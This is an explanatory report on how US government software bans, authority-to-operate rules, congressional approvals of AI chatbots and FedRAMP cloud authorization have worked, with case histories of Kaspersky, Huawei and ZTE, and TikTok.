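# How government bans and authorization rules for software have shaped the adoption of AI tools

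## How can a government control the software its staff use?

Like any large employer, a government decides which software its employees may use at work, but it can also write that decision into law. These rules do not apply to the public, and a civil servant who may not open TikTok on a work phone can usually open it on a private one. The best-known American cases concern the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, and the video app TikTok. Congress barred all of them by name from federal business between 2017 and 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and officials soon began to apply the same controls to generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request.

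Software controls fit chatbots imperfectly because an agency can buy a chatbot as a product, but it also runs on somebody else's computers, which receive whatever the user types, and anyone with a browser can use one for free. Officials have three ways to control its use. A ban forbids those it covers from buying or using a named product or supplier. An authorization is the official approval a product needs before an agency may use it. An internal use rule is an institution's own rule on which tools its staff may use, on which devices and with which data.

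| | Ban | Authorization | Internal use rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | Congress, or a senior official acting under a statute | A senior official of the agency that will use the system | The institution's administrators, and often each office below them |
| Whom it binds | Agencies and their contractors | The agency and whoever runs the system for it | Employees, including their use of work data on personal devices |
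| What triggers it | A judgment that a supplier is dangerous | An agency's wish to run a system | A new tool, an incident or demand from staff |
| How it ends | Repeal or withdrawal; a waiver lifts it for one buyer | Expiry, withdrawal or a major change to the system | The institution rewrites it |
| The default | Anything off the list is open | Nothing runs before approval | Depends on the text |

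The default for unlisted software matters because both ban lists and authorization lists lag behind the market. Under a ban, staff can use a new chatbot from an unknown company until someone lists it, even if it is harmful. Under authorization, they must wait until an official has time to examine it, even if it is harmless. An internal use rule mostly governs conduct, so an employee can break it by pasting the wrong document into an approved tool.

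### The powers behind a ban

Several US legal powers can keep a product or a supplier out of government:

- Congress can name a company in a statute, as it did with Kaspersky and with Huawei and ZTE in successive annual defense acts, and with TikTok in a spending act.
- Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence can each order the agencies in their field to exclude a supplier or remove a product.
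- A separate statute lets the Secretary of Defense keep a supplier out of contracts for national security systems because of supply chain risk.
- The head of any executive agency has a similar power over that agency's own purchases.
- The Department of Homeland Security can issue binding security directives to civilian agencies.

In the purchasing rules, "supply chain risk" means the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions to it or extract data through it, in order to spy on or disrupt the systems that depend on it. Jaikaran (2021), in *Federal Cybersecurity*, described one such attack, in which Russian hackers got into the update service of SolarWinds, whose software manages other organizations' networks, and sent malware to its customers along with the updates. By February 2021, investigators knew that the hackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about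 100 companies. Because SolarWinds is an American company, a list of suspect foreign suppliers would not have stopped the attack.

A statute on its own does not tell a purchasing officer what to put in a contract. That is the job of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for agency purchasing, whose codified text scatters the product bans across several parts and more than a dozen separate clauses. The version that agencies now use, published as *FAR Overhaul*, gathers them in Part 40. A single section lists eight prohibitions:

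- TikTok;
- Kaspersky;
- certain foreign drones;
- telecommunications and surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and others;
- anything under a FASCSA order;
- dealings that break Treasury sanctions;
- restricted business in Sudan;
- restricted business with Iran.

An agency may not sign, renew or extend a contract that would breach any of them, unless an exception or waiver applies. None of the eight entries names an AI developer, although a FASCSA order could name one.

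In July 2026, Part 40 of the codified regulation still contained only the drone ban, and the other prohibitions were still in Parts 4 and 25 (LexBlog, 2026). Agencies use the new Part 40, which gathers the prohibitions together, through "class deviations". In a class deviation, an agency instructs its own buyers to follow a different text. *FAR Class Deviation (Number 25-23) for FAR Part 40* (Courtney) gave that instruction at Homeland Security, effective November 2025. *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 40* (Manning, 2026) did the same at the government's personnel office the following May. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) pairs the common text with a supplement for military buyers.

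In June 2026 the council that writes the regulation proposed making the arrangement permanent. The law firm Wiley describes the proposal in *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026). By submitting an offer, a contractor would represent that it complies with several of the prohibitions, based on a "reasonable inquiry" into information it already has. The inquiry would not need to include an audit. If the contractor could not make that representation, it would have 72 hours to disclose the problem. Enforcement would therefore depend heavily on what contractors know about their own suppliers. The proposal would also clarify that an employee's use of their own equipment does not by itself count as the contractor's "use" of banned telecommunications gear.

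### The authority to operate

Even software that no ban covers needs approval before a federal agency can use it. This requirement comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). Under the U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities*, the head of each agency must protect its information and systems, including systems that a contractor runs for it, in proportion to the harm that a breach would cause. The agency must assess its risks, reduce them to "an acceptable level", test its controls at least once a year and hold its staff accountable for following its security program. It must also obey exclusion and removal orders, so complying with a FASCSA ban is part of the same duty. The White House budget office sets policy and Homeland Security gives operational help, but as Jaikaran explained, each agency carries out the work itself.

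A named official has to accept the risk of running an application, and does so in a document called an authority to operate (ATO). In the IRS's template, *Authorization to Operate / Attestation of Security Assessment*, the official confirms having reviewed the assessment and declares that the risk "to agency operations, assets, or individuals" from running the application is acceptable.

The federal health insurance agency, CMS, has published how it gets to that signature. The team that owns a system assembles a package, which includes a security plan, an assessor's report on how well the safeguards work, a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them, a privacy assessment and a plan for outages. After several reviewers go through it, the chief information officer weighs how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do, then grants or refuses the authority. Only the chief information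 officer may make that decision. The authority usually lasts three years, with tests every year, but a major change ends it early and sends the system back for reassessment. New software, a change in what information the system collects, or a breach can count as a major change. If the vendor of an AI service replaces the underlying model several times a year, somebody has to decide which replacements count as major changes.

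CMS also grants an "authorization to use" for services it does not own or manage, which best fits a commercial chatbot. Because each agency accepts risk for itself, a vendor could face the same examination dozens of times. FedRAMP, a US program, is meant to reduce this repetition by assessing cloud services once so that many agencies can reuse the result.

Agencies can fail to manage risk even when the law requires them to. In 2015 Chinese government hackers took records on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. Jaikaran noted that the agency's inspector general had reported security failings there for years, but the agency had not fixed them.

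### Why Congress makes its own rules

These rules do not bind a senator's office. Congress has never settled on one definition of "agency", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer*, so whom a statute covers depends on its own wording. FISMA covers the executive branch and the independent regulators, and Part 40 governs purchases by executive agencies. The legislature is also left out for a constitutional reason. If an executive official could decide which computers and programs lawmakers use, the executive branch would have some power over the legislature that oversees it.

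Each chamber therefore relies on its own administrators. *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Ward, 2025) describes how the House divides the work between the Chief Administrative Officer, who runs the chamber's technology, and the Committee on House Administration. The officer's staff examine a cloud product's security, technical design and legal terms against standards the committee has approved. They then make a recommendation, and the committee decides whether to authorize the product. By December 2025, more than 90 applications had passed. The process amounts to authorization, though its legal basis is different. The House added an AI policy in September 2024, and the committee's announcement, *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024), invited all staff to propose tools.

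The Sergeant at Arms does the equivalent work in the Senate. Aubrey Wilson of the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation explained in FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* that the Senate has sorted approvals into two tiers since October 2025, one for non-sensitive data and one for official Senate data. Neither chamber publishes its list of approved tools or its criteria. Wilson complains that outsiders cannot hold the chambers to account or compare them with executive agencies, whose policies are more often public.

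### Why the version of a product matters

"ChatGPT" or "Claude" on an approved list can mean quite different things, because the same underlying model reaches users in several forms.

A person who uses a consumer chatbot opens an individual account and accepts the vendor's standard terms. The vendor stores the conversations and, depending on the terms and settings, may train future models on them. The employer cannot see the account or delete what is in it. An enterprise version is covered by a contract with the institution, which controls the accounts and can negotiate how long the vendor keeps data and whether it may train on them. A government edition also gives public bodies a separate environment or separate terms. For example, the Copilot Chat service that the Senate approved runs in Microsoft's government cloud.

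An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. An agency can run it on its own machines, so no text needs to leave its systems and the developer cannot cut off access, but the agency must then do the security work that a vendor would otherwise do. Bans are also harder to apply to these models, because an order against a company's app does not clearly cover a copy of its model on someone else's server.

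An agentic tool takes actions by itself, such as opening files, running code or sending messages. It may come in any of the forms above, but it differs in how much it can reach. When the Senate's technology office approved Copilot, it assured staff that the tool "does not search internal drives, shared folders, email" or other Senate resources on its own, and has access only to what a user puts in a prompt. An agent would not have that limit. Keeping Pace, the POPVOX Foundation's newsletter, reported that no parliament had formally approved agents for internal use. McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices in September 2026 had chatbots but still no authorization for the more advanced tools.

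### One letter, several checks

Suppose a man writes to his representative in the House about a delayed disability payment and includes his name, address and diagnosis. A junior aide with forty such letters to read wants to use a chatbot to summarize this one in three lines.

The first check is on the product. A cloud tool that the House neither owns nor has under contract needs approval, because its vendor could leak or lose data. Ward cited a vendor whose technical limitations caused one member's office to lose all its constituent records. The House has cleared Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026).

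If the aide then opens a personal account, the letter is stored on the vendor's servers under terms that the House never negotiated, and it stays there after the aide leaves the job. This would be unapproved use, even though the brand is on the approved list. One Republican aide told The Washington Post about exporting years of text messages and contacts into a personal Claude account to build a database of reporters.

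House guidance also forbids putting sensitive material, including constituent information, into a chatbot. To have the letter summarized, the aide must first remove whatever identifies the writer, and deleting the name may not be enough if the diagnosis is rare and the town is small. The risk is to the constituent, who wrote only to their representative. The House has tried to reduce that risk in its own pilot, CaseCompass, which anonymizes casework from 14 offices before analyzing it.

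The aide's own office may have even stricter rules. According to a commentary from the think tank AEI, the chambers' technology staff prefer to let each member set the limits. A House office that wants Copilot is supposed to have a written policy. One template, *Generative AI Use Policy*, has a line for the employee's signature and recommends chatbots for "summarizing public documents", which does not cover a constituent's letter. Somebody also has to compare the summary with the letter, because chatbots make things up and a wrong summary could lead the office to pursue the wrong payment.

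Other offices would handle the same letter differently. A Senate aide has tools approved for official Senate data, so the chamber's rules might allow the aide to enter the whole letter, though the policy is not public. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office forbids uploading constituents' personal information whatever the chamber allows, and it holds unannounced spot checks. At a federal agency, most of the scrutiny would come before staff used the tool, when buyers checked the product against Part 40 and an official signed to accept its risks.

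The House decides which products to approve, but otherwise relies on aides to know and follow the rules, and most staff who spoke to The Washington Post did not know them. Violations can in theory lead to dismissal, fines or prison, but nobody the paper asked could name a case of formal discipline. The data rule also depends on a person choosing what to paste. But in December 2025, Ward told a House subcommittee that the chamber was preparing to roll out an AI platform connected to offices' Outlook and OneDrive data, which may already include letters that arrived by email.

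## What did bans on software and equipment achieve before generative AI?

Several of the product bans in Part 40 are older than ChatGPT, so they have a track record. Most of the public evidence on Kaspersky, Huawei, ZTE and TikTok concerns whether the products were removed. An agency can scan its computers and report whether a banned program is still there. It is much harder to know whether a foreign intelligence service learned less as a result, because the officials who might know keep the answer classified, and a spy who loses one way in can look for another.

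### Kaspersky

Kaspersky Lab, based in Moscow, was one of the world's four largest cybersecurity vendors when US officials turned against it in 2017. Jeanette Manfra, then a senior cybersecurity official at Homeland Security, gave Congress three reasons: some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law let the intelligence services compel the company's help, and antivirus software has deep access to any computer it protects. Russia could exploit that access even if the company was unwilling.

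There was little public evidence that this had happened. In October 2017 The Wall Street Journal reported that hackers had used Kaspersky's software in 2015 to steal National Security Agency material, which a contractor had kept on a home computer. The government would not confirm the story. When a committee chairman asked Manfra whether Kaspersky products had led to any breaches, she first declined to comment, then said there was no "conclusive evidence" that they had, according to Nextgov's *DHS finds Kaspersky software at 15 percent of agencies* (2017). If the press reports were right, a ban on government use would not have prevented the theft, because the software was on the contractor's home computer.

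Homeland Security issued its directive on September 13, 2017. *BOD 17-01*, published by the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave civilian agencies 30 days to look for Kaspersky-branded products, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to start removing them. Agencies then had to report monthly until they finished. The directive did not cover national security systems or Kaspersky code inside other companies' products.

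Two months later, Manfra told a House subcommittee that 96 of 102 agencies had completed the search (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Bolstering the Government's Cybersecurity*, 2018). About 15 percent of those, or roughly 14 agencies, had found Kaspersky software. Many had never chosen it, as it often came bundled with computers they had bought. The other six agencies were very small, some with only 6 to 10 staff, and Homeland Security was helping them search.

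Agencies could remove only the software they could find. NASA had found and deleted a few copies of Kaspersky software since 2013, although it had no record of buying any. Its chief information officer said the agency had only a fragmented view of its network, which has more than 160,000 components, until new monitoring tools arrived. The Defense Department also searched its systems and found nothing, though the directive did not cover all of them. It had decided against using Kaspersky some years earlier because of intelligence that its witness would not discuss in public. The witness did not know whether anyone had warned other agencies.

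These results are good evidence that agencies looked for Kaspersky-branded products and began to remove what they found. They are weaker evidence of what an uninstalled program might leave behind. One congressman cited a consultant's advice that the safest remedy was to replace the whole hard drive. The directive called for agencies to list their replacement costs but gave no total. The total was probably modest, since few agencies had the software.

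Congress went further that December. Section 1634 of the defense act for fiscal 2018 barred every part of the federal government from using anything that Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part", starting on October 1, 2018. That wording covered Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products, which remained hard to find in practice. The section did not exempt national security systems.

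### Why Kaspersky lost in court

Kaspersky sued over both the directive and the statute. It argued mainly that Section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial. The Constitution forbids such laws. In its complaint, Kaspersky Lab (2018) argued that no court had found against it and that Congress had less burdensome options.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Kaspersky in November 2018. Judge Tatel (2018), in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, wrote for the court that the statute plainly singled out the company, so the case depended on whether the statute was a punishment. The most important test was whether the burden on Kaspersky was so far out of proportion to the law's stated purpose that the purpose looked like a pretext. The court thought the government easily passed this test, because Congress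 had heard experts warn of a serious risk and did not have to wait for harm before removing the product.

Kaspersky had suggested alternatives, including an expiry date and the ordinary procedure for debarring a contractor. But debarment applies only to future contracts, so it would have left the software on machines that already had it. Tatel found that the other suggestions would either have protected the government less or have spared the company very little. Other cybersecurity firms also did business in Russia, but Congress could reasonably start with the one that experts had warned about.

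The company also argued that the law branded it as disloyal, as earlier unconstitutional laws had branded former Confederates and communists. Tatel replied that a company's reputation is a business asset, and that losing some of it is unlike the disgrace a person suffers. He wrote that the statute amounted to "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere". The separate suit over the directive failed because striking down the directive would have left the broader statute in force.

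The judges used the hearings to establish what Congress had been told, without deciding whether it was true, so the ruling is not a finding that Kaspersky helped Russia spy. They also stressed that the government had stopped only its own use of Kaspersky's products and that everyone else could still buy them.

### The 2024 ban on US sales

That freedom ended six years later, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) banned Kaspersky from selling antivirus and cybersecurity products to anyone in the United States. The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls and foreign technology risks. The Justice Department had asked Commerce to review Kaspersky's American business nearly three years earlier, in August 2021, using a 2019 executive order on technology from foreign adversaries.

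The bureau's reasons resembled those of 2017, but it added that Russia could have Kaspersky withhold updates from chosen customers, leaving them exposed to a new virus while everyone else was protected. The bureau also said that even software that was good at catching viruses could be used against the United States, so its effectiveness did not matter. Kaspersky proposed technical safeguards and changes to its American staffing and operations. The bureau rejected them, largely because foreign employees, including some in Russia, would still have access to the systems. The detailed reasoning is in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot evaluate it.

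Kaspersky had to stop signing new US customers on July 20, 2024, and stop sending updates on September 29. The order exempted purely informational training and advice. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024), existing users could keep using the software without penalty, but at their own risk. An antivirus program that no longer receives updates soon stops recognizing new threats.

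After the US ban, Kaspersky handed its US antivirus users to the Pango Group, which owns UltraAV. Kaspersky's software then began installing UltraAV on nearly a million American machines and deleting itself, according to SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines*. One user quoted by SecurityWeek had received no notice and could not uninstall the replacement. TechRadar's *US Kaspersky customers report replacement antivirus forcibly installed following ban* mentioned emails supposedly sent weeks earlier, but users said they had no chance to decline. The switch illustrated the regulators' concern, since a vendor had replaced the security software on its customers' computers without asking them.

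The ban's financial effect on Kaspersky was large in North America and hard to see worldwide. Eugene Kaspersky, the founder, wrote in 2017 that active federal licenses were worth less than $54,000 to the company, a tiny share of its US sales. Yet Kaspersky (2019) reported that North American sales fell by 25 percent in 2018. Most of that loss must have come from customers the ban did not cover. The ban was probably only part of the reason, since the retailer Best Buy had dropped the product days before the directive. Worldwide revenue still rose by 4 percent, to $726 million.

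Kaspersky kept growing after it lost the US market. It reported record sales of $822 million for 2024 (Lanka Business News, *Kaspersky reports 2024 financial results with record revenue*). For 2025, it reported about $836 million, up 4 percent after adjusting for exchange rates, with strong sales to businesses (Kaspersky, 2026). These are all the company's own figures, and the 3 percent fall it reported in consumer sales for 2025 excludes the US market, which makes the decline look smaller.

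### Huawei and ZTE

A scan can find most antivirus software, but telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE may be deep inside a network that the government does not own. US officials feared that China could order the companies to intercept or disrupt traffic passing through their equipment.

The public evidence against Huawei and ZTE was also mostly about what could happen. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee urged agencies and companies to avoid both suppliers, complaining that they had not properly explained their ties to the Chinese state. Its public report did not prove that they had spied for China. In 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to breaking US sanctions by shipping equipment to Iran, which gave officials a reason to distrust it but is not espionage. In 2019 British inspectors reported serious engineering flaws in Huawei's products but did not attribute them to Chinese state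 interference.

Congress first barred Huawei and ZTE equipment from the Pentagon's nuclear deterrence and homeland defense missions, in Section 1656 of the same defense act that banned Kaspersky. Section 889 of the following year's act applied to the whole executive branch. It also covered certain equipment from three other Chinese companies, the radio maker Hytera and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua.

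Section 889 has two main prohibitions. Part A, in force since August 13, 2019, bars agencies from buying products or services that rely on the banned equipment as a substantial or essential component, or as critical technology. Part B, which took effect a year later, covers government suppliers' own use of the equipment, even in work unrelated to the government.

Suppose a company wants to sell office chairs to the Army and uses Huawei equipment to run the network at a warehouse that serves only private customers. The chairs comply with Part A because they contain no Huawei parts. But Part B bars the Army from signing a contract with the company because the company uses the banned equipment. The law exempts some connections to other carriers' networks, such as roaming, and equipment that cannot read or redirect the data passing through it.

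Part B was expensive because every contractor had to find out what it was using. When the government issued the rule in 2020, it estimated that compliance would cost about $12 billion in the first year and more than $2 billion each year after that. What contractors actually spent may have been quite different.

Agency heads could grant a supplier a temporary waiver if it disclosed its banned equipment and had a plan to remove it. The Director of National Intelligence could also grant waivers, and in August 2020 gave the Pentagon one for low-risk purchases such as food and clothing, which was later extended to September 2022. The conditions are stricter for nuclear and homeland defense missions. Under the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation*, the current military purchasing text, the Secretary of War can waive the ban for one year and must certify to Congress that the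 equipment is being phased out.

Like the proposed Part 40, the same text relies on suppliers' declarations. If a bidder declares that it does not provide the banned equipment, the purchasing officer may accept that unless there is an independent reason to doubt it. In 2023 the inspector general of the General Services Administration, which runs many of the government's shared contracts, found that vendors were still offering prohibited telecommunications items on those contracts. The inspector general criticized the agency for relying too heavily on vendors' statements about their products.

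Removing equipment that was already in private networks required public money. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help smaller phone and internet companies replace their Huawei and ZTE equipment, but the eligible costs came to nearly $5 billion. Congress authorized about $3 billion more in December 2024, more than four years after creating the program. For much of that time, some companies had to keep running equipment that the government had declared a security threat.

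Section 889 probably had little effect on Huawei's worldwide revenue, because the company sold little to US agencies. Revenue rose in 2019 and 2020, then fell by nearly 30 percent in 2021, after US export controls had cut off its supply of advanced chips. By 2024 it was close to its earlier peak. Similarly, a US ban on supplying ZTE with parts halted that company's main operations in 2018 until it reached a settlement. Both companies depended far more on American suppliers than on sales to the US government.

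Huawei also challenged Section 889 as a bill of attainder. A federal judge in Texas rejected the claim in February 2020, relying partly on the Kaspersky ruling.

### TikTok

With TikTok, the government was trying to remove an app that its employees had installed themselves. Officials said the Chinese government could demand data about American users from TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, or influence which videos those users saw. In December 2022, ByteDance admitted that its employees had improperly obtained journalists' data while trying to trace leaks. This showed that staff could misuse the data, but it was not evidence that the Chinese government had received it.

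Congress passed the No TikTok on Government Devices Act that same month. The act required the White House budget office, OMB, to write standards for removing the app from executive agencies' devices. OMB published them in February 2023 and gave agencies 30 days to delete TikTok and block access to it. The law allows exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

In June 2023 the purchasing regulators extended the TikTok ban to contractors. The ban covers an employee's own phone if the employee uses it for work under a federal contract, such as answering a client agency's emails, but exempts a phone never used for that work. The rule is much narrower than Part B of Section 889, which covers a contractor's equipment wherever it is.

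An audit of the IRS suggests that deleting TikTok was easier than blocking every route to it. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported in late 2023 that the agency had not fully complied with the ban, and that staff in its criminal investigation division could still reach TikTok on about 2,800 mobile devices. The audit tested whether staff could open TikTok, not whether anyone had used it to collect government data.

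More than half the states also banned TikTok from government devices, mostly between late 2022 and mid-2023. Several public universities blocked the app on campus networks, though students could get around the block by switching to mobile data. Some governors later issued similar orders against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot.

The device bans did not noticeably reduce TikTok's popularity. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who said they used it rose from 21 percent in 2021 to 33 percent in 2023 and 37 percent in 2025. Use might have grown faster without the bans, but they applied to work devices, and most users had never had the app on one.

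In April 2024 Congress passed a separate law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or lose access to American app stores. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, and the app went offline for less than a day. President Trump then repeatedly delayed enforcement. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred much of the US operation to a joint venture led by American and other investors and kept a stake of just under 20 percent.

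The deal did not end the TikTok ban on agency devices, because the 2022 law names TikTok itself and has no provision that lifts the ban when the owner changes. TikTok is still on the Part 40 list. The White House had opened its own TikTok account in August 2025, while the ban was in force.

### How bans spread beyond the government

In all three cases, officials began with the government's own systems and later restricted contractors and the wider market.

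| | Government systems | Contractors | Wider market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | Directive in 2017; statutory ban from 2018 | Contract clause in 2018 | Ban on US sales in 2024 |
| Huawei and ZTE | Part A from 2019 | Part B from 2020 | No approvals for new equipment from 2022 |
| TikTok | Device law in 2022 | Contract clause in 2023 | Sale-or-ban law in 2024 |

One reason is that the stated risk usually extends beyond government networks. Contractors hold government data, and officials take work home. If Russia could exploit antivirus software on an agency's computers, it could do the same at a power company. A government also needs less justification to change what it buys than to restrict what the public may buy, so its own systems are the easiest place to start. The early bans then help justify later ones. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the 2024 Kaspersky ban, it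 listed the 2017 directive, the statute and a 2022 listing by the Federal Communications Commission as earlier steps in the same effort.

Three famous cases cannot show how often bans spread from government to the wider market, because bans that stay inside government attract less attention. The early bans also did not make the later ones inevitable. Each extension needed its own legal authority, and Russia's full invasion of Ukraine came between Kaspersky's first ban and its last. The market restrictions were only partial. Americans could keep their copies of Kaspersky, and the 2022 rule on Huawei and ZTE stopped approvals of new equipment but did not outlaw models that regulators had already approved.

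Courts also give governments more freedom to restrict apps when they act as employers than when they regulate the public. Texas banned TikTok from state devices and networks, including those at public universities, and a federal judge upheld the policy in December 2023 against a challenge from researchers. Two weeks earlier, another federal judge had blocked a Montana law that would have banned the app for everyone in the state, finding that the law probably violated the First Amendment.

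## How does cloud authorization work, and what did it achieve?

Authorization applies even to suppliers that nobody suspects, whereas the bans on Kaspersky, Huawei, ZTE and TikTok kept out suppliers that officials already distrusted. The US government began rating the security of commercial computer systems in the 1980s, and its early programs had several of the problems that FedRAMP later had.

### The Orange Book and the Common Criteria

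Staff at the government's National Computer Security Center rated the security of computer systems under a 1985 Department of Defense standard known as the Orange Book. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) lists the standard's seven classes. Class D, the lowest, was for systems that had been evaluated but did not qualify for a higher class. A C2 system required users to log in and recorded each user's actions. For A1, the highest class, the maker had to verify the design with formal methods.

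The council complained that vendors got no reward for security that exceeded the criteria or met their purpose in another way. A company that wanted a rating therefore had good reason to design its product around them. The criteria also reflected military priorities, concentrating on keeping secrets and giving little attention to networks or to whether data stayed accurate. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner (2015) wrote that evaluations were slow and expensive, that they emphasized features customers did not value, and that vendors lost interest.

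Private laboratories do the testing under the Common Criteria, the international standard that replaced the Orange Book. The vendor picks an accredited laboratory, negotiates the price and writes down the security claims that the laboratory will check. In the United States, the National Security Agency managed the office that reviewed the results and issued certificates. From July 2002, federal policy required national security systems to use evaluated security products, so vendors had to take part if they wanted to sell to those customers. By 2006, 22 countries had agreed to recognize each other's certificates, so vendors didn't have to repeat the evaluation in every market.

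A certificate covered one version of a product. When the vendor released the next version, it had to request a new evaluation or have the changes checked, and customers could not buy a certified copy of the new version in the meantime. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, asked agencies about this for *Information Assurance* (2006). Of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 10 reported that the versions on the list of evaluated products were not current. Seven said the list lacked products they needed.

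Vendors could also withdraw a security feature from the evaluation if the laboratory found a flaw in it, and had to fix only the flaws in what remained. Even so, program officials told GAO that nearly every product had flaws and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. But the program had never collected figures on those flaws and fixes, partly because of nondisclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors, so it could not show how much difference the testing made. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and a prominent critic, told GCN (2007) that evaluation was no worse than other kinds of inspection but was "not cost-effective".

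### How a service gets through FedRAMP

A cloud service keeps an agency's data on the vendor's computers, and the vendor can change the software at any time. The White House budget office, OMB, created FedRAMP for such services in 2011, and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. Executive agencies had until June 2014 to start using it for all their cloud services, except private clouds that serve a single organization and run inside federal buildings.

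GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes the traditional procedure. Suppose an agency wants to use a small company's scheduling software, which no other agency has tried:

1. **Impact level.** The company works out how much harm a failure could do. The level is Low if the harm would be limited, Moderate if it would be serious, and High if it could be severe or catastrophic, as with many police, emergency and health systems. Each level has its own baseline, a standard set of security controls.
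2. **Sponsor.** The company needs an agency that is willing to examine the service first. The agency, the company and the FedRAMP office hold a meeting to plan the work.
3. **Assessor.** The company hires an accredited outside firm to test its controls.
4. **Security package.** The company and the assessor put together a security plan, test results and a schedule of fixes, much as CMS teams do for their own systems.
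5. **Authority to operate.** The sponsoring agency reviews the package, has the company fix problems, and signs its own acceptance of the risk.
6. **FedRAMP's review.** The FedRAMP office reads the assessor's documents and may ask for more fixes. It then lists the service as authorized.

Other agencies can now reuse the package without repeating the tests, but each must read the results, decide whether the risk is acceptable for its own purposes and sign its own authority to operate. In 2026 FedRAMP renamed its approval a "certification" to avoid confusion with an agency's authority to operate, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

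There used to be a second route, in which a board of the chief information officers of Defense, Homeland Security and GSA picked services that many agencies wanted and reviewed them itself. Some agency officials thought these reviews were slower but more detailed than those by individual agencies. By October 2024 the board had been shut for nearly a year, and FedRAMP had no working replacement.

Continuous monitoring follows approval. The company works through its list of weaknesses and has its core controls retested at least once a year. Under the traditional rules, it also needed permission before making a significant change to the service. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, said in 2023 that permission took 4 to 12 months, which recreated the Common Criteria's problem with old versions. In 2025, FedRAMP began testing an alternative that lets companies notify their government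 customers of changes without waiting for approval.

### Time, cost and output

Agencies reused each other's authorization work. The 24 largest agencies held 390 authorizations through FedRAMP in June 2017, 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023. By then FedRAMP had authorized 300 services, so there were about five agency authorizations per service. Use was uneven, with six agencies holding at least 100 each and 13 holding fewer than 50.

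The program was much worse at adding new services. FedRAMP (2025) described itself as "operating in crisis" in October 2024, when it had authorized only a little more than 350 services in 13 years. Its final review alone took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. A company starting from scratch could expect the whole process to take two to three years, if it could find a sponsor.

Sponsors were scarce partly because the first agency to sponsor a service bore the cost of examining it, while every later agency benefited. Each agency therefore had reason to wait for another to go first. One trade group said in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used.

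GAO asked six agencies what it had cost them to sponsor services between 2020 and 2022. Five gave estimates:

| Agency | Services with an estimate | Estimated cost of sponsoring each |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 27 | About $380,000 |
| Treasury | 5 | $205,000 to $706,000 |
| Homeland Security | 7 | $12,000 to $378,000 |
| Health and Human Services | 18 | About $69,000 for 16 services; $16,000 for two |
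| Small Business Administration | 2 | About $18,000 |

The sixth agency, the Department of Labor, did not track the cost. The range is wide partly because some agencies counted the cost of authorizing their own systems that used the service and others did not. Vendors also counted different things. Eight companies reported costs of between $300,000 and $3.7 million. One that reported about $367,000 had counted only the assessor's fee, while a small business that reported $3 million had included staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. OMB wanted FedRAMP to save money, but GAO found that it had never told agencies which costs to record, so OMB cannot tell whether the program saved any.

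FedRAMP itself has said that its requirements had in effect forced companies to build separate government editions, leaving civil servants with software that cost more and worked less well than the commercial product. Nearly every service it authorized in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was one of these government editions.

The number of authorizations then rose sharply. FedRAMP authorized 49 services in fiscal 2024, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). In fiscal 2025, it authorized 131 through the traditional route and another 13 through a pilot of FedRAMP 20x, its new automated route. GSA estimated that the wait had fallen from over a year to about five weeks.

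Much of that year's output came from clearing a backlog of nearly 90 services. By the end of July, FedRAMP (2025) had authorized 118 products that year but received only 69 new traditional packages, which was still a record. The program had also changed the purpose of its final review from eliminating risk to making sure that agencies had enough information to judge it. Some of the time saved probably came from asking companies for less. The shorter wait also doesn't count the months a company spends finding a sponsor and preparing its package.

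Growth seems to have slowed since then. MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services* reported 502 services in spring 2026, and FedRAMP listed 557 on November 22, including 37 authorized through 20x. Adding the 2025 authorizations to the earlier total gives roughly 500 services in September 2025, so the list grew by only about 60 in the next 14 months. More services than that may have been authorized, since any removals would offset additions to the list.

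FedRAMP stopped publishing its reuse figures in July 2026, which makes it harder to check how well reuse is working. Its public summary for fiscal 2025 also omits the number of denials, although the law requires an annual report to Congress on how many authorizations were submitted, issued and denied.

### Agencies that went around FedRAMP

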